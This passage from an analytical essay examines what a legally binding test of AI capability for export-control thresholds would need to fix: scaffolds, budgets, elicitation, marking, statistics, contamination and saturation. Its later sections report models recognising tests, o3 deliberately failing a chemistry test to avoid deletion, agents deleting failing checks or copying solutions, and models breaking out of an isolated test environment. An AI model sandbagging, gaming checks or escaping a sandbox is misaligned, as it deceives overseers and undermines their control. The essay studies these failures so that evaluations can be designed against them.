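Until the list takes effect, exporters have to register before sending any of the listed technologies abroad, and the ministry leaves them to judge whether their technology is listed. A company that is unsure can ask officials or register anyway. Registration is a small burden, so the vague limits do little harm for now. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered, then released models openly and licensed them abroad. After the list takes effect, a company that exports an agent it wrongly judged to be below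 the limits will have exported a restricted technology without a licence.

The public could comment on the indicators and the choice of technologies until 15 November. By early December the ministry didn't appear to have published a final list or a response to the comments. Officials can therefore still add a test method, by citing a standard or writing the test conditions into a note as the EU's Annex I does.

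### The US order of June 2026

The US government has also restricted AI models without a threshold that developers could check. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make the American developer Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July, as Lawfare reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

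The Department doesn't appear to have published any criterion for the order, such as training compute or test scores. The AI Diffusion Rule's limit of 10²⁶ operations was still formally in the regulations that month, but the Bureau had announced a year earlier that it was dropping the rule. A separate executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their most capable models, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about that framework.

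Nvidia had faced a similar order for its H20 chip, but officials told the company which properties mattered, so its engineers knew what to change. Another AI developer who read about the June order could not have told from any published figure whether its next model would be treated the same way.

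## What would a standard test of AI capability have to specify?

China's draft of October 2026 sets figures for agents but, as far as anyone has reported, includes no test to go with them. The US order of June included neither figures nor a test. For a figure such as "90 per cent success" to mean the same thing in two laboratories, lawmakers need an evaluation protocol, a written procedure that specifies how to test a model, as ISO 230-2 and the notes to 2B001 do for a lathe.

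A hypothetical law might require a licence to export any AI model that can solve at least 60 per cent of a set of programming tasks. Each choice a tester makes can change whether a model meets that threshold.

### The model or the whole agent?

Under ISO 230-2, testers measure a complete machine, but a language model on its own is rarely complete in that sense. To fix a fault in a large program, for example, it needs a scaffold that lets it open files, run commands and try again.

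Changing the scaffold can affect a test score about as much as changing the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent with a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent with Anthropic's own, Claude Code, on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compares entries on the leaderboard of SWE-bench, a related test with 500 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, appears there with nine scaffolds, and its scores range from 33.6 to 63.4 per cent. The median gap between best and worst scores was 15.6 points for models entered with at least two scaffolds, and 12 points for scaffolds entered with at least two models.

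Different teams submitted those entries, and some probably worked harder than others, so the scaffold isn't the only cause. A small experiment in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) isolates the scaffold's effect better. Three models attempted the same 15 customer-service tasks, with only the scaffold setting changed, and one model's score moved by as much as four tasks. But chance alone could move a score by two tasks, so 15 tasks are too few to show much about any single scaffold.

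What to test depends on what is exported. A buyer who receives the weights can connect them to any scaffold, so a protocol for weights should name several scaffolds and count the highest score, just as 2B001 controls a lathe if a single axis is precise enough. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also recommends using several scaffolds to judge a model, but treating the scaffold as part of what is tested when judging a finished system. For an agent framework sold without a model, the protocol has to name the models to test it with, or the exporter can pick a weak one.

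The standard would have to specify which weights were tested. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and often release a compressed copy with its weights rounded to shorter numbers. NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, warns in its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), that hosting companies may offer the same model with materially different capabilities. An official could confirm that the tested weights are the exported ones by comparing their hashes, short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters the file.

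Safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests can also lower its score. Suppose the invented law covered chemistry instead of programming, and a model refused 20 of 100 tasks and solved 56 of the other 80. It would score 56 per cent. If it could have solved 14 of the refused tasks, it would score 70 per cent without the safeguards. A buyer who has the weights can train the refusals away, so a test used to control the export of weights should be run with the safeguards off. NAAIMES asks testers only to record whether the safeguards were on and to justify the choice.

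### Budgets, settings and human help

The main condition to specify when testing a model is probably how much work the tester lets it do, just as temperature is the main condition for a lathe. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that larger budgets raised success rates on cyber tasks, and NAAIMES cites this result in its advice on settings.

A time limit is a poor way to set the budget. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a test of human-written puzzles, allowed 600 seconds for each call to a model. Two models exceeded the limit on 20 of the 255 puzzles in its shared set. With the missing answers left out, Kimi K3 scored 65.0 per cent and Grok 4.7 scored 55.0. Rerunning the puzzles recovered some of the answers and lowered the scores to 62.9 and 50.6, because models tend to run out of time on the puzzles they find hardest.

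Leaving out late answers therefore inflates a slow model's score. If they counted as failures, an exporter could lower a model's score by running the test on slow chips. A token budget avoids both problems, since a model doesn't use more tokens on a slower chip. A dollar budget would buy more computation each year as prices fell, so the test would get easier without any change to the law.

The protocol also needs to specify sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into each answer. NAAIMES explains that even with the randomness set to zero, answers still vary between runs for other reasons, such as how the host groups requests into batches.

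Many models have an adjustable reasoning effort, which sets how long they work on a problem before answering. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, and found that extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. Testing at a medium setting might therefore barely affect a model's score on one set of tasks but lower it a good deal on another. For an export control, the highest available setting is the natural choice, because the buyer can use it too.

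Practice is least settled on how much human help to allow during a test. An engineer who corrects an agent once an hour may turn many failures into successes, so a law about what a model can do alone has to forbid such help during the test. If lawmakers worry more about what a person can do with a model's help, they need an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. NIST, the US standards agency, opened a draft guide to such studies for comment in November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (SI appears to stand for superintelligence.) The comment period ends on 22 February 2027.

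### How hard should the tester try?

A model's test results can vary widely with elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools and further training. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench, with low elicitation and 62.2 per cent with high. Under the invented law, the model would need a licence only on the second result.

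In export-control lists, the old machine-tool entries and the note to 2B006 both count every feasible correction, because a manufacturer could gain by leaving some out. A developer who wants to avoid a licence has a similar incentive to understate a model's capability.

A protocol could set a minimum effort for testers: a list of scaffolds, a number of prompt variants, a fixed amount of extra training and a number of days of skilled work. "The best possible result" won't work as a legal standard, because a later tester may find a better prompt. The protocol could also require a new test after a set period, as the note to 2B001 does every eighteen months for lathes near the limit.

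Elicitation can also push the score too high. A tester who adjusts a prompt until it works on particular tasks learns little about how well it works on others. NAAIMES therefore recommends using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the reported score. It calls failing to keep these sets separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

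If a threshold test had 100 tasks, that split would leave only 20 to 30 for the final score. With 25 tasks, the standard error is about 10 points, meaning that chance alone would typically put the measured score about that far from the true one. NAAIMES presents the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets matters more. A legal test would do better with a separate final set of several hundred tasks that nobody uses for tuning.

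### Tasks and marking

The tasks correspond to the target positions on a lathe axis, which ISO 230-2 spreads over the whole axis with random shifts. A tester could similarly divide a large pool of programming tasks into ten kinds of work and draw 40 at random from each. The law would have to define the pool, because the mix of tasks partly determines which model looks stronger. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) compared seven models on about 100 software tasks. Its two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, differed by 40 points or more on 14 of them, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six.

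How questions are selected also sets a test's difficulty. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. That makes sense for finding weaknesses, but a model that scores 97 per cent on their test wouldn't necessarily score 97 per cent on easy questions in general.

ISO also forbids targets at the points where the machine stores a correction, and the equivalent for AI is to keep the tasks away from developers. Bordoloi (2026) reports that NIST launched a programme in August that tests models on data their developers can't see, beginning with image analysis. Keeping the tasks secret solves only part of the problem, since models can also recognise that they are being tested or become too capable for the test to measure.

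The standard would also have to specify how answers are marked. For programming, the tester can often check the repaired program by running it. Free-text answers need a judge, usually another language model, and the choice of judge may matter less than people expect. *Puzzling-Bench* compared three judges from two model families and found that switching judges changed no score by more than 1.6 points. Switching the reference answer changed the stronger models' scores by up to 2.8 points.

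A faulty answer key can do more damage than a poor judge. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance, describes grading errors in the customer-service test τ-bench. These errors made AI agents look overconfident, because agents that were rightly sure of their answers were marked wrong. When the Princeton researchers used only tasks with a verified key, almost all the agents' scores for predicting their own success rose.

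If the judge is a commercial model, its provider may update or withdraw it, so the law would contain something like an undated reference. The protocol should name an exact version whose weights someone keeps. It also needs a rule for handling cheating. Models sometimes pass a programming task by deleting the check that their program fails, and NAAIMES advises testers to search transcripts for such shortcuts.

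### One try, any try or every try

ISO 230-2 requires five approaches from each direction because scatter cannot be measured from a single approach. It cannot be measured from a single run of a model either. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* ran each task five times and covered 699 pairs of a model and a task. In 26 pairs the model earned full marks every time, and in 14 it earned nothing every time. In the other 94 per cent, the score varied between runs or the model earned only part of the marks. On the SWE-bench leaderboard, five combinations of model and scaffold appear more than once. Their scores differed by a median of 5.4 points between submissions, and in one case by 23.

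A standard test would have to specify how to combine the results of repeated runs. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they required consistent success across repeated runs and all versions in a family, the average fell to 85.8 per cent. Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time gets four independent questions all right about 89 per cent of the time. But for one of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently was 80 percentage points.

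*EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, counts how many of 226 questions each model got right in three, two, one or none of three runs. Those counts give three different scores for the same answers:

| Model | Average of single runs | Right at least once in three | Right all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8% | 91.2% | 85.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.9% | 93.4% | 81.0% |
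| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62.1% | 77.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.4% | 62.8% | 18.6% |

With a limit of 60 per cent, GPT-6 Luna would need a licence only if one success in three attempts counted as a pass. Haiku would need one unless a pass required success on every attempt. Sonnet scores higher than Opus on the middle measure and lower on the other two.

Whether to measure success at least once or consistency should depend on how a buyer would use the model. Someone looking for a way to break into a computer can try five times and keep the attempt that works, so success at least once is the better measure. A military planner who relies on an agent to direct vehicles can't discard the bad runs, so consistency matters more. The machine-tool entry is like the first case. It counts the better direction because a buyer can always approach from that side.

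Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds can inflate scores. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random gets 25 per cent on one try, but over five tries it answers 76 per cent of the questions correctly at least once. The measure makes sense only for tasks where the user could tell which attempt had worked.

### Fifty-five out of a hundred

Suppose a model solves 55 of 100 tasks under the invented law, which sets its limit at 60 per cent. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error is

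√(0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.05

or 5 points. The 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 45 to 65 per cent, and the limit lies inside it. The tester can't say which side the model is on, so the uncertainty rule decides.

For lathes, the EU ignores uncertainty and uses the measured value, which here would mean no licence. Lawmakers could instead require a licence unless the developer shows that the true rate is below 60 per cent, which takes an interval that ends below that limit. The interval here does not, so the developer would need a licence. Or they could require a licence only if officials show that the true rate is 60 per cent or more. Officials could not show that here, so the developer would not need one.

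More runs and more tasks don't help equally. Suppose the model always solves 35 of the tasks, solves another 40 half the time and never solves the remaining 25. Its average is still 55. The table compares four ways of testing it, with the average result for each:

| Test | Score | 95% interval | Licence if the score stands as measured | Licence unless the developer shows it is below 60 | Licence only if officials show it is 60 or more |
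|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run | 55 | 45–65 | No | Yes | No |
| 100 tasks, average of five runs | 55 | 47–63 | No | Yes | No |
| 400 tasks, one run | 55 | 50.1–59.9 | No | No | No |
| 100 tasks, best of five runs | 74 | 65–82 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Running the same 100 tasks five times takes more attempts than running 400 tasks once, but it narrows the interval much less, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks the tester happened to draw. With 400 tasks, the interval just excludes the limit. Best-of-five scoring instead measures whether a model can solve a task at least once in five attempts, and it puts the same model well over the limit. Lawmakers who switched to it without raising the limit would control many more models.

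All these intervals assume that the law is about the whole pool of tasks. If it is instead about only the 100 listed tasks, the only uncertainty comes from the 40 tasks that the model solves half the time. After five runs, the interval then shrinks to about 52 to 58, which excludes the limit. NIST makes the same distinction in AI 800-3, a statistical report from February 2026, where benchmark accuracy concerns a fixed set of items and generalized accuracy concerns the wider set they represent. For 22 models, NIST used a method that accounts for each item's difficulty, and found that it estimated uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods.

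An export control should aim at generalized accuracy, because buyers will use the model on tasks outside the test. It is harder to decide who should bear the risk of measurement error. Comparing the measured score directly with the threshold gives every developer a definite answer, but a model whose true rate is 62 per cent has about a 30 per cent chance of scoring below a 60 per cent threshold on 100 tasks. If officials must prove that a model is over the threshold, the developer benefits from a small test with a wide confidence interval. If the developer must prove that the model is under it, the developer has a reason to pay for more tasks.

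There is a good case for the last of these when the item is a set of weights, because nobody can recall weights sent by mistake, but it lowers the effective limit. A developer whose model scores 58 per cent would need about 2,340 tasks to show that it was under 60 per cent, and at current costs for long programming tasks, most developers would apply for the licence instead.

### What belongs in the report

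A lathe's test report records the temperatures, the warm-up and the instrument positions. For an AI model, NAAIMES asks testers to keep full logs of inputs and outputs, the judge's logs, the versions of the model and the test code, the hosting company, and every setting. NIST notes that some published benchmark results still omit error bars, which would be a serious gap in a report used to decide a licence application.

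An exporter's report should also list the tests it doesn't rely on. Suppose a developer has a model with a true success rate of 62 per cent and runs the 100-task test five times, drawing fresh tasks each time. The chance that at least one score falls below 60 is more than 80 per cent, and the developer could submit that one. The remedy is to register each test before running it, so that the authority knows how many results to expect. NAAIMES describes this step, called preregistration, as best practice for AI evaluations.

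Full publication is sometimes unwise. Canada's AI safety institute has argued for openness about method combined with "selective disclosure" of sensitive material, such as test questions on chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). For a licence, the developer could send everything to the authority and publish a summary.

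### What the drafted standards leave open

The most detailed published guidance comes from NIST and the NAAIMES network. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft has three parts, on choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. NAAIMES completed its own document in July, building on the NIST draft.

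The comparison with ISO 230-2 below draws mainly on the NAAIMES text. The last column lists what a legal threshold would still need.

| Clause | Machine tools | Drafted guidance for AI | Still to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Complete machine, no workpiece | Record model version, host and safeguards | Hash of the weights, named scaffolds, safeguards off |
| Conditions | 20 °C, or corrected to it | Record sampling settings and reasoning effort | Token budget, effort setting, late answers |
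| Elicitation | Best configuration (measuring machines, 2B006) | Tune on separate tasks, record every change | Minimum effort, and who makes it |
| Tasks | At least five targets, randomly shifted | Enough to give the precision needed | The pool, the number and the draw |
| Runs | Five from each direction | Several, within the budget | An exact number |
| Scorer | Usually a laser interferometer | Check automatic judges against people | Judge version, answer key, rule on cheating |
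| Statistic | Four standard deviations, worst target, better direction | Choose one that fits the purpose | One formula |
| Uncertainty | Ignored | Report an interval or standard error | Who gets the benefit of the doubt |
| Report | Temperatures, warm-up, positions | Logs, code version, settings | Every registered test, and who receives it |

Under the guidance in most rows, testers should make a sensible choice and record it. That suits a company comparing models for its own use, but an exporter could follow the guidance fully and still pick the scaffold, number of runs and statistic that gave the lowest score.

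The researchers at Princeton made a related criticism of AI 800-2. The draft treats the number of runs per task as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty, but they argued that several runs should be a basic requirement. They used five per task in their own study of 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. They also found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability barely improved, so a threshold based on average accuracy and one based on consistency would have given increasingly different results over that period.

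The limited scope of the NAAIMES guidance is a bigger gap than any one clause. The guidance excludes tests of agents, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. China's draft is meant to control agents, and applying a threshold requires interpreting a test result. AISI expects the network to concentrate on agents next.

Other projects are moving away from fixed tests. In August NIST (2026) released a draft of TEVV-Athlon, a framework for designing evaluations to suit each application. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026), contrasts it with "one-size-fits-all tests". Tailored evaluations make sense for a hospital that wants to know whether a system works in its own wards, but a licensing officer needs different exporters to run the same test.

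International standards offer some pieces of such a test. ISO and the IEC have a specification for measuring how well a model sorts items into classes, ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022, and a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. NIST (2025) also proposed an outline for a testing standard, a "zero draft" that it plans to hand to standards bodies, and took comments on it until September 2025. NIST described it as an overarching framework that would help people design their own approach and fit with ISO/IEC's work. None of these is an equivalent of ISO 230-2 for AI capability, with a set number of runs and a formula for calculating the result.

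The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to law. As NAAIMES notes, its safety chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and their results to hold outside the test. These aims are right, but a developer and an official could both meet them and still get different scores.

### A score without a unit

Even a test that specified everything above might not count as a measurement, because capability has no unit like the metre. Physicists define the metre by the speed of light, so 0.9 micrometres is the same length everywhere. A capability score is the share of chosen tasks that a model solved, so the value of a point depends on which tasks were chosen. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 94.8 and 94.9 per cent on MaScQA, a materials science test, but were 18.7 points apart on *FrontierMat* (2026), a harder test in the same field. In an undated draft on its AI measurement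 work, NIST doubted that any single meaningful measure could cover all of AI.

The objection would also rule out existing controls, because control lists already use scales that somebody made up. Adjusted Peak Performance depends on weights that officials chose after looking at benchmark results, and ISO's bearing classes are grades set by agreement. A licensing system needs different laboratories to get the same result for the same item, and higher results to correspond to more of what lawmakers fear.

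Psychologists have long tested the first of these for exams that also have no unit. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) applies two of their checks to AI models, testing whether a model behaves the same way when a question is repeated and when irrelevant details change. *FrontierMat*'s developers ran a related check by drawing their problems at random 10,000 times. GPT-6 Astra came first among five models in 97 per cent of the draws.

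That result concerns how models rank, but a limit of 60 per cent depends on the score itself. A rule could avoid this problem by requiring a licence for any model that does at least as well as a named reference model on the same tasks under the same conditions. If the tasks turn out harder than intended, both models' scores fall. Until 2019, metrologists defined the kilogram in the same way, by comparison with a metal cylinder kept near Paris.

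The evidence on whether rankings survive a change of scaffold is mixed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a 2026 study of 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks in which rankings stayed stable even as absolute scores became harder to predict. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* measured how similarly different scaffolds ranked the same models. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a test of using websites, with an interval from almost zero to 0.58, to 0.85 on a test of reproducing scientific results. A reference model would therefore work well for some tests and poorly for others, and the drafters would have to check each test before relying on one.

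The objection still applies to the second requirement. A lathe's UPR is easy to link to a danger, because a lathe with a low UPR can cut the precise parts that worry governments. Linking a score of 60 per cent on a set of programming tasks to a danger abroad takes much more argument. NAAIMES asks testers to justify that link and suggests comparing scores with a baseline such as human performance, which would at least let lawmakers judge whether 60 per cent is a high score.

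Lawmakers can shorten the argument linking a test result to a harm by narrowing the threshold. That argument would be long and disputed for "general capability", but much shorter for the ability to break into a fully updated server within a fixed token budget, because the test is itself an example of the harm. But each danger then needs its own threshold, with its own pool of tasks, scorer and rule about how hard testers must try.

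## How would the test stay valid once models are trained on it, recognise it or outgrow it?

A tester can measure lathe axes by the same procedure for decades, because a lathe doesn't learn the test. An AI test becomes less valid over time, because its tasks can end up in training data, models can recognise it and score below their ability, and ordinary progress can bring all the leading models close to full marks. A model can also become more capable after its test, when somebody connects it to better software.

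### When the tasks end up in training data

Developers train models on text from the internet, some of which contains test questions with their answers. Researchers call this contamination. The 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, come from public software projects that many developers also use as training material. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that, for some tasks, all three models tested (one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the task text.

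Researchers have deliberately trained models on leaked benchmark questions to measure the effect on scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a small model averaged 42.5 per cent on six benchmarks after training on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3 per cent after training on a similar number that included three copies of every benchmark question. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed models that other researchers had trained on leaked questions. The leak raised scores by about 19 points on average, compared with reworded versions of the same questions.

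Under the invented law, which sets a limit of 60 per cent on programming tasks, contamination would usually hurt the exporter. If it added 19 points to the score of a model with a true rate of 48 per cent, the model would score 67 and exceed the limit. Developers therefore have a reason to keep these tasks out of their training data, a reason that public leaderboards don't give them. But a developer could also dismiss any high score as memorisation, and officials would need fresh tasks to disprove that claim. A dishonest developer who had the tasks could train a model to fail them.

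Contamination does less harm to comparisons between models. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on original and reworded questions, and no model moved more than three places. A rule that compares each model with a named reference model would therefore still work if contamination affected both equally. The evidence comes from older models, such as Llama 2 and 3, and there were exceptions, including Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, which had a 16-point advantage on one mathematics benchmark.

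Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that keeping the tasks private closes only one of five routes to contamination. The table applies their scheme to a programming test.

| Route | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The task itself | The task and its fix are on a public website | Private tasks |
| Source material | The task is private, but its writer adapted a public bug report | Control over sources, tasks that combine several |
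| Later events | The training data includes a later release with the fix in it | Tasks newer than the training data |
| The pattern | The task is new but follows a common template | Changed names, numbers and structure |
| The test run | The agent finds the fix online or in the project's files | An isolated computer, review of transcripts |

The last route has already spoiled results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key, but the breakout shows that isolation can fail with the kind of model an export control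 would be meant to catch.

Two outside coders also applied the five-part scheme to 29 published documents. Their median agreement was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A law requiring developers to declare which routes they had closed would probably produce inconsistent answers.

Exam boards deal with leaks by writing parallel forms, which are versions of an exam meant to be equally hard. In Xiao and Cheng's data, rewording one benchmark lowered scores by about 21 points even for clean models, those not trained on the test, so a limit of 60 on the original would correspond to roughly 39 on the new version. A maintainer would have to try each version on models known to be clean and adjust the limit. Reworded questions can leak too, and models trained on them looked clean when Xiao and Cheng compared scores on the original and reworded questions. Only newly written questions revealed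 those models' 33-point advantage.

Models sometimes perform quite differently on private tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. NIST used tests that included private benchmarks and found V4 closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Contamination may explain part of that gap, but DeepSeek may also have reported the benchmarks that suited its model best.

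### When a model recognises the test

Keeping tasks private doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. When a random test transcript was compared with a random real one, the models had rated the test as more likely to be a test between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. In each family of closed models, the newest did best.

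A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. Newer models may differ. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice described a quick experiment in a setting built to tempt models into cheating. When the prompt included a line identifying the setting as a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Peralice calls the result very tentative.

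*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer safeguards. The audit linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

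For an export threshold, the worry is that a model will score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test along with a note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted failing ones. An export law also attaches a consequence to a high score, and models may learn about that law from their training data.

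One staged experiment doesn't establish how often this happens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a check of 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous biological, chemical and cyber abilities, which found no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results. Anthropic calls the check lightweight, and another model rated the transcripts. The developer can also cause the problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that bad actors could train a model to do badly on such tests. Mitutoyo needed substitute software to make its measuring machines look inaccurate, but here the fault would be in the model's weights.

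A modest amount of sandbagging would defeat the invented law. Suppose a model could solve 70 per cent of the tasks but deliberately fails a quarter of those, so it scores 52.5 per cent. With 400 tasks, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 48 to 57, so the model would avoid control even if the law made the developer prove that the true rate was below 60. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks are drawn, but not for deliberate failure.

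A high score on clean tasks is therefore good evidence of ability, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing, and a law that exempts any low-scoring model relies on that weaker evidence. Lawmakers could also use training compute as a criterion, since a model can't change it by answering badly. Models above a compute limit would be presumed to need a licence, and developers could rebut that presumption, as they can the one in the EU's AI Act. A low score would be one part of the developer's case for an exemption, alongside transcripts and results after further training on similar tasks.

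The law also needs a rule for tests that produce no usable result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Without such a rule, a developer whose export test ended this way could argue that nobody had shown the model to be over the limit. Requiring a licence in such cases would remove the benefit of spoiling a test.

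### When every leading model passes

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and the differences between their scores are too small to distinguish from chance. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) puts the life of a modern benchmark at months, compared with years for older ones.

SWE-bench Verified lasted about eighteen months. In the six months to February 2026, the best score on it rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. OpenAI then stopped reporting it and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July, less than five months after making it, mainly because it estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were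 broken.

If lawmakers had set a limit of 60 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro when the best model scored 23.3 per cent, no model would have needed a licence at first. If scores had then risen at a steady rate, the best model would have crossed the limit after just over five months, and for a while only the leading models would have needed a licence. As other developers caught up, the limit would have covered more and more ordinary models.

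Computer limits aged in the same way, and officials kept raising them, but a test score can't go above 100. On a flawed test, the useful range ends sooner. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70. The best model scored 80.3, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks have checks that accept incomplete work, and others require details that the instructions leave out. A limit raised from 60 to 80 would therefore partly reflect how models cope with bad tasks.

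Whether it matters that more models pass the test depends on what the law is for. If lawmakers want to control an ability that is dangerous in itself, such as breaking into a fully updated server, the limit keeps its meaning as more models pass it, just as 0.9 micrometres does for lathes. The control may still fail if buyers can get the same ability from an unrestricted supplier. If lawmakers want to control only the most advanced models, they need a harder test every year or so.

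Saturation can also make a result impossible to interpret. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards could run online influence campaigns. The score fell within the range the company associates with one of its own risk thresholds, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. An export law would need a rule for whether such a model requires a licence.

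Starting with harder tasks could make a test last longer. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* suggests that the best models should score 0.1 to 10 per cent at the start. A limit of 60 on such a test would exempt every current model, so the limit would have to start low. Alternatively, a tester could count only the hardest tasks in an old test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that these tasks hold much of the remaining information, partly because they are less likely to have leaked. But a score based on 50 hard tasks has a 95 per cent confidence interval of up to 14 points each way.

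### When a model improves after the test

Users can get more out of an exported model later, even if its weights don't change. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the effect of larger token budgets on scores in several tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, raising the budget from the usual 64,000 output tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points (± 10.4). On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the budget to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. A protocol that sets a generous budget would remove much of this problem, but it wouldn't account for gains from scaffolds and fine-tuning methods that don't exist yet.

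Safeguards can also weaken after a test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared six models used directly with the same models inside scaffolds, over about 60,000 runs. With one simple scaffold, which divided the work into parts and merged the answers, about one more case in every 14 failed the safety benchmarks.

Lawmakers could allow for later gains with a safety margin. If they expect users to add 12 points to a tested model's score, they can start requiring a licence at 48 instead of 60. To cover the top of the range found on Humanity's Last Exam, about 22 points, they would have to start at 38. That threshold would cover many models that never get near 60.

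AI developers use margins of this kind in their own safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one policy that calls the margin a "safety buffer" and provides for more frequent tests if progress exceeds it. The assessment gave that policy only 25 per cent for how it accounts for later improvements, and asked how the developer had ensured the buffer was wide enough.

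The eighteen-month rule for machine tools near the limit would be too slow for AI models. Anthropic released *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) on 9 June, version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 on 9 November. At that pace, about seven new versions would appear in eighteen months. Each new set of weights should therefore need its own test, however recent the last one was. Unchanged weights might reasonably be retested every six months, or sooner if a much better scaffold appears.

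A retest is useful only while someone can still act on the result. If a model is found to be over the limit, a developer that runs it on its own computers can restrict access. It can't do that for weights already sent abroad, so a retest affects only later shipments. The margin therefore has to be wider for exported weights than for a model that stays on the developer's computers, where retests could play a larger part.

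### Secret tasks or a public test?

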